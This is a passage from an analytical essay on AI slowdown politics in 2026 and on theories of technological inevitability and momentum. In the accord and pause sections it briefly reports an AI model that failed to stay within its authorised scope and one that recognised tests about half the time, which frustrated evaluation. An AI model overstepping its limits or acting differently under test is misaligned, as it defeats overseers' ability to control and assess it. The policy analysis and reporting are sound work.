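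Three days after his remark about brakes, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

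Nothing in the accord limits how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did bring in Meta, whose head, Mark Zuckerberg, had seen no need for a general slowdown. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about building public confidence that the technology works as intended, and that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. The accord might affect the form of AI a little, since the companies promised to ensure that their models don't break into other computer systems, but they can keep that promise without delaying any releases.

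Trump may refuse to slow AI because China would not slow down too, which would be a failure of coordination between countries, or he may want rapid progress whatever China does. Talks between the two countries might eventually help show which. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both governments, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI.

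The governments intended the channel for emergencies. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, each side would need to find out quickly whether it was under attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet on 18 and 19 November, quotes an investor who asks what counts as an incident and who will answer the call. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Neither government had offered to slow down if the other did. The channel could still make a later agreement easier by giving the two governments some experience of telling each other about their AI failures.

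In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questioned whether America needs such an agreement. It puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Learning from American work therefore closes about half of the potential gap, and if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. If the companies only delayed releasing their models, the lead might even grow, though their internal capabilities would advance as fast as before.

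These are estimates of something nobody has tried, and a Chinese company that fell less far behind than expected might make progress on its own. But if they are roughly right, the American government could require American companies to slow down without waiting for China. Its failure to do so would then be due less to a coordination problem than to its own preferences.

### Companies that paused alone

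In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. The table includes three pauses after safety incidents or warnings about a model's capabilities, and one that Anthropic described as a precaution. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause that month. Details of the fourth pause come from Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and press reports on that essay.

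| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release; its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run stayed on hold until 28 August | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests by outside parties; some riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
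| OpenAI, September | Most training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | It shelved a model planned for October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | It kept its existing products on sale |

These pauses show that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, neither company would have paused. A likely reason they did is that a company that has just lost control of its own systems also has to fear theft, lawsuits or a worse accident, so rushing ahead is no longer clearly the better choice. The two companies may also have had enough of a lead to pause without falling behind, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where more capable teams take more care when each knows only its own capability.

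The costs were real but limited. OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The August pause, by contrast, delayed Astra's release but did not achieve its purpose of settling whether the model was safe, as far as outside testers were concerned. Rodriguez recounts that they could not tell, partly because the model could recognise a test about half the time, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

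### The proposals of November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. The delay was closer to a redirection than a simple postponement, because Anthropic tied it to particular safeguards and said it would extend the delay if those safeguards were not good enough by January.

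Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but it looks smaller against the pace of AI development as a whole. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff a few weeks earlier. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if Anthropic had stopped all such work for six weeks of a year, which it did not, the remaining 46 weeks at double speed would still have produced about 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

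Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would impose similar limits on every leading developer and block the training or release of models above certain thresholds until safety and security had improved to match. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

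OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wants AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. This would change the order of development, because companies would have to develop ways to monitor models before making them more capable. OpenAI also complained that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", so it is asking for almost the same assurance that players need in the Stag Hunt.

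By the end of November, the two companies were asking for rules on what has to come first, as well as more time. Apart from Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule, these were still proposals and did not constrain anyone's training.

### What the public and AI workers want

Polls suggest that a majority of Americans would support a slower pace of AI development. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. In a poll released in 2025 alongside another open letter, about two in three American adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

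The two results are similar in size but measure different wishes. Someone who finds AI too fast might be content with Anthropic's six weeks, while someone who wants proof of safety first might have to wait for decades. The second figure also combines people who never want superintelligence with people who would welcome it once it was safe. Like the Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI as a threat, neither result shows how much respondents would give up. It would be better for pollsters to ask whether people would still want to slow down if it meant, for example, a five-year delay in new medicines.

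The July statement is some evidence of what people who work on AI think, but it is no substitute for a survey, because the signatories chose themselves and the number who read it and declined is unknown. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from its first day, lists 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Almost a quarter therefore withheld their names even from a cautious request, perhaps because they feared for their jobs or because their employers had rules about public statements.

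Despite apparent agreement on slowing AI, people therefore disagree partly about the goal itself. Most of the public may want proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence, the employees want the option to slow down, Amodei wants slower progress but not a halt, and Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown. Supporters of the 2025 letter faced the same difficulty when the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that it did not explain how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

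Difficulty coordinating held the companies back more than lack of power did, and they repeatedly made their promises conditional on what rivals did. For the public, lack of power was the larger obstacle, because its opinion had no direct effect on any training run. The public can act only through government, and in September the president said no. That could change, since Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

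### Whether the endorsements are sincere

Perhaps the companies endorse a collective slowdown because it requires nothing of them until the others join. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on Anthropic's November announcement of a pause, argues this. In June its author had described an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The new pause does not depend on rivals, but outsiders never saw the original training date, and Anthropic alone decides when the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic announced the pause eleven days after its shares began trading, and had already listed the delay among the risks in its October filing for investors. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products.

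WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors saw no cost. According to the blog post, a major stock index was adding the company that day, so funds had to buy the shares regardless. The blog post also accepts that the delay probably happened, because a false statement in a filing carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic held back another model, Mythos, from February to June, which Amodei said probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. Anthropic did not mention this until October, which suggests that it was not interested only in publicity.

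Suppose a company would lose 100 from a law that slowed everyone down, but would gain 2 in goodwill by publicly supporting it. If its support raises the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, its expected loss is 1, so it supports a law it does not want. If its support raises the chance by five points, its expected loss is 5, so it keeps quiet or lobbies against the law. A company that would benefit from the law supports it in both cases. Support that is unlikely to change the outcome, such as praise for a slowdown that the president has already refused, is therefore weak evidence of what a company wants.

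Amodei's proposals could supply stronger evidence if Congress takes them up. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wants every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, several times longer than the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself. If such a bill comes close to passing, each company's lobbyists will have to decide whether to help it through, and a company that supported it expecting it to fail will risk being bound by it.

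## Mentality: ways of thinking that put technology beyond choice

Even a bill that nearly passes offers only the choices its drafters thought of. The mentality explanation concerns choices that people never think of or dismiss as impossible without investigation. Jacques Ellul attributed this to a fixation on efficiency, Martin Heidegger to a habit of seeing everything as a resource, and Langdon Winner to a lack of attention. Dotson built on Ellul and Winner to explain how the belief that nobody can steer technology sustains itself.

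### Ellul, Heidegger and Winner

Ellul, a French sociologist, set out his account in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. By "technique" he meant the search for the most efficient means in every field, including office work and politics as well as machinery. Once experts have identified the most efficient method, he thought, people stop considering other grounds for choosing. The invented town's traffic study, for example, records how many cars each street can carry in an hour but not whether children can play there, so a quiet street looks like wasted space. The study gives nobody an occasion to argue that quiet matters, even though no councillor has ever argued that it is worthless.

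However, methods can't be ranked by efficiency until someone has decided what to measure. If the council counted people instead of cars, it would find a full bus lane far more efficient than a car lane. Ellul therefore also needs to explain who picks the measure and why. Countries also sometimes knowingly reject the most efficient method, as when they ban child labour or refuse to knock down an old town centre.

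The German philosopher Heidegger thought the trouble began earlier, in how things appear to people before they measure anything. He called the modern outlook "Enframing". Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, explains that under Enframing everything looks like "standing-reserve", a stock of resources to order and control. A river, for example, looks like a supply of electricity. In his *Memorial Address*, a 1955 speech, Heidegger said that nature had become "a gigantic gasoline station". He contrasted calculative thinking, which works out the most economical way to reach a given goal, with meditative thinking, which considers what the goals and plans mean. He thought people needed both but feared that calculative thinking would one day be the only kind left.

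If Heidegger was right, a stronger will to master technology repeats the problem. Scientists in 1955 wanted to know how to tame atomic energy so that it could not break out and destroy everything. Heidegger saw this as more calculation, because it still treated the world as a store of energy to be managed better. Shakeri argues similarly that AI techniques that make a model fairer, or better at estimating its own uncertainty, improve calculation "without questioning the primacy of calculation itself". Heidegger expected the taming to succeed and would hardly have disputed that a safe reactor is better than an unsafe one, but he worried that nobody would ask what the energy was for.

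Heidegger offers little help to anyone who wants to redirect a technology. He said in a speech that technological advance "can never be stopped", though he thought people would be at its mercy only if they gave up meditative thinking. He recommended "releasement", which means using technical devices while remaining able to let go of them. This might change how someone lives with a technology without changing what engineers build. The speech also shows the risk of being certain about the course of technology. Heidegger thought atomic energy would soon secure the world's energy supply for ever, but seventy years later it provides only a small part.

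Winner, an American political theorist, thought people were mostly not paying attention. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) he wrote that we "so willingly sleepwalk" through changes to the conditions of everyday life, which he called technological somnambulism. People regulate a technology once its harm is obvious, but they rarely ask in advance how it will oblige them to live. Winner therefore compared technology to legislation. When the invented town's supermarket moved to the ring road, residents without cars lost their food shop, as they could have under a new law, but nobody debated the move or voted on it. Many then bought cars. Winner called this "reverse adaptation", because people adjust their expectations to suit the technology instead of demanding technology that suits them.

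Winner's account leaves more room for politics than Heidegger's, because a sleepwalker can wake up. Winner wanted citizens to try out alternative designs as well as call for regulation. But the sleepwalking metaphor doesn't explain why people pay so little attention to technology, or why they stop paying attention again after each scandal.

### Dotson's loop

Dotson offers an explanation based on governing mentalities, tacit assumptions that shape what people argue about in politics. One of these is the technological imperative, the belief that "can" implies "ought": if people are able to build something, they should build it and adapt to it. Together with the belief that technology develops by its own logic, it starts a loop:

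1. People believe that a technology is coming anyway and that progress means keeping up with it.
2. Since they see no choice, nobody puts one on the political agenda. Political scientists call this non-decision.
3. The government helps people adapt instead, for instance with subsidies, training or new roads.
4. The technology spreads, and homes, jobs and habits come to depend on it.
5. People find that they can't do without it and conclude that it was inevitable, which makes them readier to believe the same of the next technology.

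Nobody has to plan the loop, but some people benefit from it more than others. If a town came to depend on cars without anyone deciding that it should, no one has to defend that dependence to people who can't drive.

The technological imperative is false as a prediction. Dotson points out that it would require people to adopt every feasible invention, yet many promising technologies have failed. Someone could still believe that people *ought* to build whatever they can, however many technologies fail. *Critical Constructivism*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, provides a better answer to that belief by arguing that engineers have alternative designs, which may affect society differently. If a town can afford either a bypass or a tramway but not both, "can implies ought" implies that it should build both, so the principle can't help it choose.

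Breaking the loop is difficult. To make cars optional, an American city would have to coordinate its building codes, road design and transport planning for years. In what Dotson calls a Catch-22, voters will support this only if they believe such planning can work, but living in a city where everyone needs a car teaches them that it can't.

He also accepts that people who feel they have no choice can be right. Students may think they need attention drugs because they are competing with others who take them, and suburban families need a car because the shops are miles away. The first case is explained by a coordination problem and the second by momentum. Mentality adds to these explanations only if people believe they have no choice before such pressures exist, or still believe it after the pressures ease.

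Dotson's other governing mentality is "permissionless innovation". Vinton Cerf of Google apparently coined the phrase in 2012, and Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, turned it into a general principle. Thierer thinks that people should be free to try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society can deal with any problems later. His reason is that nobody can foresee technology's course, whereas a determinist believes the course is fixed. Dotson thinks the result is much the same, because citizens again wait and adapt. He adds that the people who adapt are often not the ones who benefit. A taxi driver who loses his living to a ride-hailing app, for example, has to adapt but is unlikely to benefit.

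But Thierer argues for his principle in books and reports, so it is a poor example of an unexamined assumption. It becomes a mentality only among people who have absorbed the conclusion without hearing the argument. Dotson's evidence that the principle was spreading is also ambiguous. He quotes Tom Wheeler, then head of the American communications regulator, who promised innovators the right to launch products "without asking anyone's permission". Wheeler was presenting new rules for internet providers at the time, so he was using the language of permissionless innovation to justify regulation.

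### Agribusiness

Dotson takes his main historical example, American farming, from the historian Shane Hamilton. In the mid-twentieth century, powerful people began using the word "agribusiness" to justify government efforts to make farming more industrial and centralised. The word made large corporate farms sound like the next stage of development, which technology and consumers had already settled.

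The case follows the loop closely. Dotson argues that once Americans had accepted the word, they gave little thought to the possible drawbacks of industrial farming. Farm policy moved toward subsidizing corporations and welcoming biotechnology less critically. Schoolbooks later presented this history as the triumph of the "green revolution" and left out most of the political decisions behind it. Campaigners who now want local farming with fewer chemicals have to argue against what looks like the natural course of history.

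Dotson calls the word only "one factor" in the change of policy, and it's hard to tell how much it mattered. Fertiliser companies and owners of big farms would have wanted subsidies whatever anyone called their industry. Many Americans also continued to think well of small family farms, though by the late 1970s farm policy only partly reflected this. Their view counts against the mentality explanation, because people who want to keep small farms know there is an alternative.

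Baur and Iles, in *Replacing humans with machines*, studied attempts to mechanise Californian fruit, nut and vegetable farms between 1945 and 1980, when faith in agricultural science was at its height. They found that ways of thinking about labour-replacing machines varied considerably from crop to crop, partly because of the plants' biology. Mechanisation's momentum depended on whether such a way of thinking took hold, and among whom. Growers of every crop lived in the same culture, so a general faith in technology can't explain why the outcome differed between crops, though it may have discouraged people from asking whether the state should support mechanisation at all. More specific ideas did seem to matter, but they developed in response to particular plants, farmers and workers.

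### Who spreads the ideas

In *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, Hess (2015) agrees with Dotson that shared assumptions can hinder democratic control, but argues that studying assumptions alone leaves out where they come from. He recommends also examining who gains from an idea (interests) and which organisations give it influence (institutions).

Hess's example is permissionless innovation, which he places within a wider movement for free markets that large corporations and conservative donors worked to build in the United States. They founded or revived think tanks and public relations firms, gained control of important media outlets and helped push moderates out of the Republican Party. On this account, the idea became common because organised groups paid to spread it. A campaigner who only offers the public a better story will probably lose to opponents with more money.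 Hess therefore looks for allies with power of their own, such as trade unions, small businesses and technology companies that would gain from the change.

Dotson (2015), in *Challenging Convergences in Lay Thought and STS Practice*, conceded most of this. He regretted mentioning the role of elites only in passing and said he had meant to study one barrier among several. He also answered a separate criticism from Raman (2015), in *The Practices of Making Innovation Public*. As Dotson reports it, she thought his plan for persuasive counter-stories would leave experts to design the public's opinions. He replied that ordinary people should help develop the stories.

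Dotson kept one argument that Hess's criticism doesn't answer. People disagree about taxes, schools and religion, but many of them talk about technology in strikingly similar terms. Dotson finds this suspicious and suggests that something is impairing their thinking. His evidence is his own impression from conversation and observation, not a measurement, and people also agree about things because they are true. But he raises a good question, because money explains why a company promotes an idea that benefits it but not why people who lose from the idea come to believe it.

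Hess's own research gives some support to the view that ideas have an independent effect. He and his students examined how supporters of renewable energy could overcome opposition in conservative American states by presenting their laws in conservative terms. If the wording of a proposal changes its chances while the interests on each side stay the same, ideas matter. A narrower version of Dotson's theory therefore remains plausible. Interested groups produce the belief that a technology is inevitable, and institutions repeat it. If the belief has an independent effect, it is on everyone else, who stop looking for alternatives although they gain nothing by it.

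This version also predicts what would happen if the think tanks and companies behind an idea all stopped promoting it. If the idea was only a cover for these groups' power, politicians should start to consider alternatives fairly soon, but if it had become a mentality, the alternatives would stay off the agenda for years.

### How AI came to seem inevitable

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is bound to transform society. AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task. They compare the arguments of prominent writers and have no survey data, so their study shows how the belief developed among influential people but not how many others hold it.

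One way of thinking that puts technology beyond choice is belief in the Singularity, the idea that technological progress will accelerate until human life changes beyond recognition. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1983 that this was inevitable. He thought people could be surer of the outcome than of the technical steps leading to it. In 1993 he added a social reason, that superintelligent machines would give their owners such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later claimed that accelerating progress was a law that had held since the Big Bang.

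More cautious writers dropped the idea of a law of the universe but, according to Fisher and Severini, kept some of its conclusions. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, presents exponential growth as something technology does by itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts, who expected human-level AI by about the middle of the century. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the people running the surveys had organised. Many may already have believed in the Singularity, in which case their forecasts are not independent evidence for it.

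Fisher and Severini conclude that defenders of the belief in AGI carry a heavy burden of proof, because they have to show that intelligence without a biological body is possible and recognisable, that the long-run pattern of history will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This seems too demanding, since someone can expect AGI soon because AI models have improved quickly, without a theory of history that goes back to the Big Bang. Rapid progress since Fisher and Severini wrote has also made such forecasts harder to dismiss as faith.

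Progress doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable, though. "AGI will arrive if companies carry on" is a forecast of what happens without a change of course. "AGI will arrive whatever anyone does" adds that no change of course would make a difference, and only this belief takes away the choice. The two beliefs can lead to opposite behaviour. Many supporters of the 2023 pause letter wanted a pause because they thought dangerous AI was on its way, and they would have had less reason to sign if they had thought nothing could stop it.

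Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AGI is inevitable can bring AGI about. Companies and governments that think AGI is certain want to build it before their rivals, and their efforts make it more likely. "If the achievement of AGI does in fact become an inevitability", they write, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was.

In the earlier Stag Hunt, the belief that nobody can stop AI could start a race by itself. Suppose two companies trusted each other enough to hold back, until a series of books and speeches convinced them that AI was unstoppable. If each then expected the other to race, both would race, and the speeches would seem to have been right. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the speeches would change nothing, because both companies would have raced anyway.

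As Hess would expect, some of those who spread the belief gain from it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies building very large models constantly claim that AGI is months or weeks away, and that this promise skews many debates about AI's effects on society. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines how influential technology commentators portray AI in public and the political consequences. Both works focus on the people who make such claims rather than on whether audiences believe them and act differently as a result.

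A claim that AI is inevitable might also be true. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, makes a historical argument for such a claim. If the argument is sound, people who accept it are simply well informed.

### Surveys and experiments

Applied to AI, the central causal claim of the mentality explanation is that believing the technology is inevitable makes people less willing to regulate it. No published survey or experiment appears to have tested this.

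The closest experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), tested beliefs about AI's effects on the environment, not about whether anyone could stop AI. The preregistered online experiment presented those effects in either a positive or a negative light to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive message made participants more optimistic about the effects and more willing to subsidise the adoption of AI, and it lowered their support for regulation. A short message can therefore change what people want the government to do, at least while they are answering a questionnaire. But people who think AI is good for the environment have a reason to want less regulation whether or not they think AI can be stopped.

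In a proper test, researchers would give everyone the same information about AI's possible benefits and harms. They would then tell one randomly chosen group that AI will arrive whatever governments decide, and another that its course depends on laws and investment. A third group would read nothing further. If Dotson is right, the first group should be less willing to support limits on AI development but no less willing to support help with adapting to it, such as retraining for people who lose their jobs. Researchers should also ask again a month later, because a short-lived change in attitude would not explain much.

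Polls count against the idea that most Americans are sleepwalking. In a University of Maryland survey (2025), respondents were given the argument that regulation may harm innovation and were receptive to it, yet majorities of both Republicans and Democrats then favoured all five of the survey's proposals for regulating AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three quarters of 2,000 American adults want strong regulation of AI development. The institute campaigns for such regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but the Maryland survey also found majority support for regulation. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about new data centres in people's own area, 49% opposed them, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. People may oppose a data centre because of their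 electricity bill and have no view on AI, but they evidently don't regard its construction as inevitable.

A weaker version of the mentality explanation fits the polls better: people take the general direction of AI for granted and see a choice only about its rules. TIME quotes Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a polling and advocacy group, as saying that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option" but that people don't want to give the industry free rein either. When his pollsters offer development with guardrails as a third option, voters overwhelmingly choose it. But voters may instead have considered stopping AI and rejected it because they want the medicines and other benefits it could bring. A pollster could find out by asking those who reject a halt whether they think it's undesirable or impossible. Only answering "impossible" would suggest a mentality, and even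 then the respondent might have good reasons.

### A cause or an excuse

People who don't want to change a technology can excuse their inaction by claiming that nobody can change it. People who believe this can say the same thing, so studying what people say won't show whether a belief is stopping them or they are making an excuse. Studying what they do when their beliefs or interests change is more informative.

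Suppose the invented town's councillors say that traffic always grows, and then visit a town that has reduced it. If their belief was holding them back, some of them should return with proposals. If it was an excuse, they will find another, such as the cost. The reverse test changes the incentive instead of the belief. If the government offers the town ten million pounds to cut traffic and the councillors drop their fatalism within a week, they probably never held it very deeply.

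Studying people who would lose from the technology also helps, because they have no use for an excuse. If taxi drivers expect driverless cars to take their jobs, but never ask their union to try to prevent it because they think nobody can, the belief may be doing real harm. Researchers would have to word their questions carefully, because a driver who says "I can't stop it" may only mean that he can't stop it alone, which is true. They should ask him whether the government could stop it if it wanted to.

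A company's lobbying can also show that its argument is an excuse. If it says that nobody can slow AI down but pays to defeat a law that would slow it, it presumably thinks the law might work. If it says that it only fears foreign rivals, offering it a binding international agreement would test that claim.

By these standards, mentality explains little about the heads of AI companies. Amodei gave reasons for rejecting a pause in 2023 and for seeking limits in 2026. He may have been wrong in 2023, but he knew there was a choice. Mentality could have had more influence earlier, though nobody has tested that either. At that time, a few researchers and investors settled on AGI as a goal, and hardly anyone outside the field discussed whether it was a good one.

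### How the critics escape

If a way of thinking is so deep that it determines what people notice, it's puzzling that Ellul, Heidegger, Winner and Dotson noticed it. A critic who says that everyone thinks this way has to explain why he is an exception or, if he says that only most people do, why they don't listen to the exceptions.

Heidegger answered that nobody loses the capacity to think. He compared thoughtlessness to a fallow field, which can still bear crops, unlike a motorway. He said anyone can think meditatively, though it takes effort and practice. This explains how critics can exist, but it also weakens the theory, because if anyone in his audience could have begun to think this way, something besides the spirit of the age must explain why so few did.

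Dotson's answer relies more on experience. He suggests that the Amish, a religious community in North America, don't regard technological change as unstoppable, and that their everyday experience of technology may matter as much to this as their religious beliefs. He also cites a study of Indian villages that took over the management of their forests, where residents came to care more about protecting the environment after they gained control. This suggests a way around the Catch-22, since a town might let residents decide about something small, such as cameras in its schools, before anyone asks them to believe in steering technology in general. The study also supports Hess, because the villages changed an institution first.

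One of Dotson's proposals is harder to defend. He suggests telling stories in which the public gains more and more control over technology through history, "even if not totally empirically correct". This would replace one inaccurate story about technology with another, and citizens who noticed would have good reason to distrust the rest of what he says. He doesn't need to exaggerate if there are enough real cases in which people stopped or redirected a technology.

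## Momentum: how technical systems become harder to change as they grow

A campaigner may persuade her whole town that it has a choice about cars without changing the traffic. Thomas Hughes, an American historian who had trained as an engineer, spent much of his career explaining why. He used the idea of technological momentum in a 1969 article on German synthetic petrol and developed it in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification in America, Britain and Germany.

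### What belongs to a system

Hughes studied whole systems because single inventions do little by themselves. A light bulb, for example, is useless without a generator, wires and someone to bill customers. According to Zachary (2015), technological systems were Hughes's main way of understanding technological change. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) counts turbines, dynamos and high-voltage grids as parts of the electrical system, along with the power companies' management, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion. In a 1987 essay he also included laws, and even coal mines, since people adapt a mine to the needs of the power stations. Customers matter too, because a power company can keep its generators in steady use only if people want electricity at different times of day.

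A change to one part of a technical system often causes trouble in another. When shipbuilders replaced wood with iron and installed electric motors, magnetic compasses became unreliable. The inventor Elmer Sperry and several rivals then developed the gyrocompass, which magnetism doesn't affect. Hughes called a lagging part a "reverse salient", after a stretch of a military front that has fallen behind the rest. A growing system keeps producing such problems, and inventors who solve them improve the existing system instead of replacing it.

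A young system takes much of its shape from the society around it. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single electricity system with several large power stations and low costs, while Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 types of supply system. A Londoner could make toast, light an office and read at home on three different kinds of electricity. Hughes traced the difference to a series of laws, beginning in 1882, by which Parliament protected the power of parishes and other local authorities. A council could not regulate or buy a system that stretched far beyond its borders, so London's systems were small. Hughes found nothing wrong with British physics, engineering courses or equipment.

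Once people have built a system, it starts to shape them. Thomas Hughes, quoted in Paprika!'s *Building on Momentum*, wrote that durable objects carry into the future the social choices built into them. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), London's patchwork of electricity supplies held back its industry while Chicago's output grew quickly. The patchwork also became hard to remove because each district had machinery made for its own supply. In 1926 Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board, which linked the best stations in a national grid and converted districts to a common frequency. Most of the grid was running by the mid-1930s, half a century after the first of the laws that had broken up the supply.

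Hughes denied that momentum was determinism. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the mid-1980s, he said that technology has "a tremendous momentum" and seldom swerves, but that he preferred to think of it "as something we have done". These views are compatible because momentum makes change harder without making it impossible. In his chapter of Smith's collection, he placed the idea between determinism and social constructivism, each of which he thought was partly right. As a system ages, constructivists are less often right about it and determinists more often.

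### What adds momentum

Money already spent on equipment can keep an inferior technology going for decades, even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose electricity from an old type of power station costs 10 pence a unit, of which 4 pence pays for the building and 6 pence for running it. A new type costs 8 pence altogether. Anyone starting from nothing would build the new type. But a company that owns an old station can't get its 4 pence back, so it compares 6 pence with 8 and keeps the old one running until it wears out. A government that wants the change sooner has to cover the 2 pence difference for every unit. Companies may also mistakenly put more money into a failing plant because closing it would mean admitting the loss.

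Experts' specialised knowledge affects which solutions look sensible to them. During the Second World War, the designers of America's first plutonium-producing reactors disagreed about how to cool them. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont generally wanted a gas, either helium or air. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had patented a refrigerator with a liquid-metal coolant, wanted liquid bismuth. His fellow physicist Eugene Wigner recommended water after a theoretical analysis, and the designers chose it. The reactors were so new that people with different training could each make a case for a different coolant. In a mature industry, almost every expert has learned on the same design, so there may be nobody left to argue for another.

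Careers and company loyalties add to this. Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to give up a product in which it had invested skill and money to take up an unrelated invention, so he often had to create a new company as well as a new device. Hughes also knew an inventor whose employer paid him to set up his own workshop, so that his work would be free of the company's bureaucracy. The managers recognized the company's momentum and found it easier to pay him to leave than to change the company.

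Regulations are often written to fit technical systems that already exist. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea hosted by Simon Fraser University, points out that Western governments usually began to regulate large technical systems after their initial growth. Rules for airports, pilots and aircraft, for example, assume airliners roughly like today's. Someone with a very different flying machine must either meet rules written for another design or persuade the government to write new ones.

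Finally, people come to depend on the system, whether they like it or not. The French car industry began with a few racing and luxury cars. *Momentum* estimates that, a century later, about a fifth of the French economy was related to cars. An investor can sell his shares in a carmaker, but someone who lives ten miles from the nearest shop can't easily stop driving. She may vote against a fuel tax even if she wishes she didn't need a car.

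### Petrol from coal

Hughes (1969) describes how a German chemical company ended up needing Hitler's help to sell petrol. Germany had little oil but plenty of coal, and by the end of the First World War its scientists were looking for a way to turn coal into petrol (Krammer, 1978, *Fueling the Third Reich*). They had a head start because the chemical company BASF had already learned to make ammonia under high pressure. BASF had also opened a large works at Leuna in 1917, and after the war it needed new uses for its equipment and experts.

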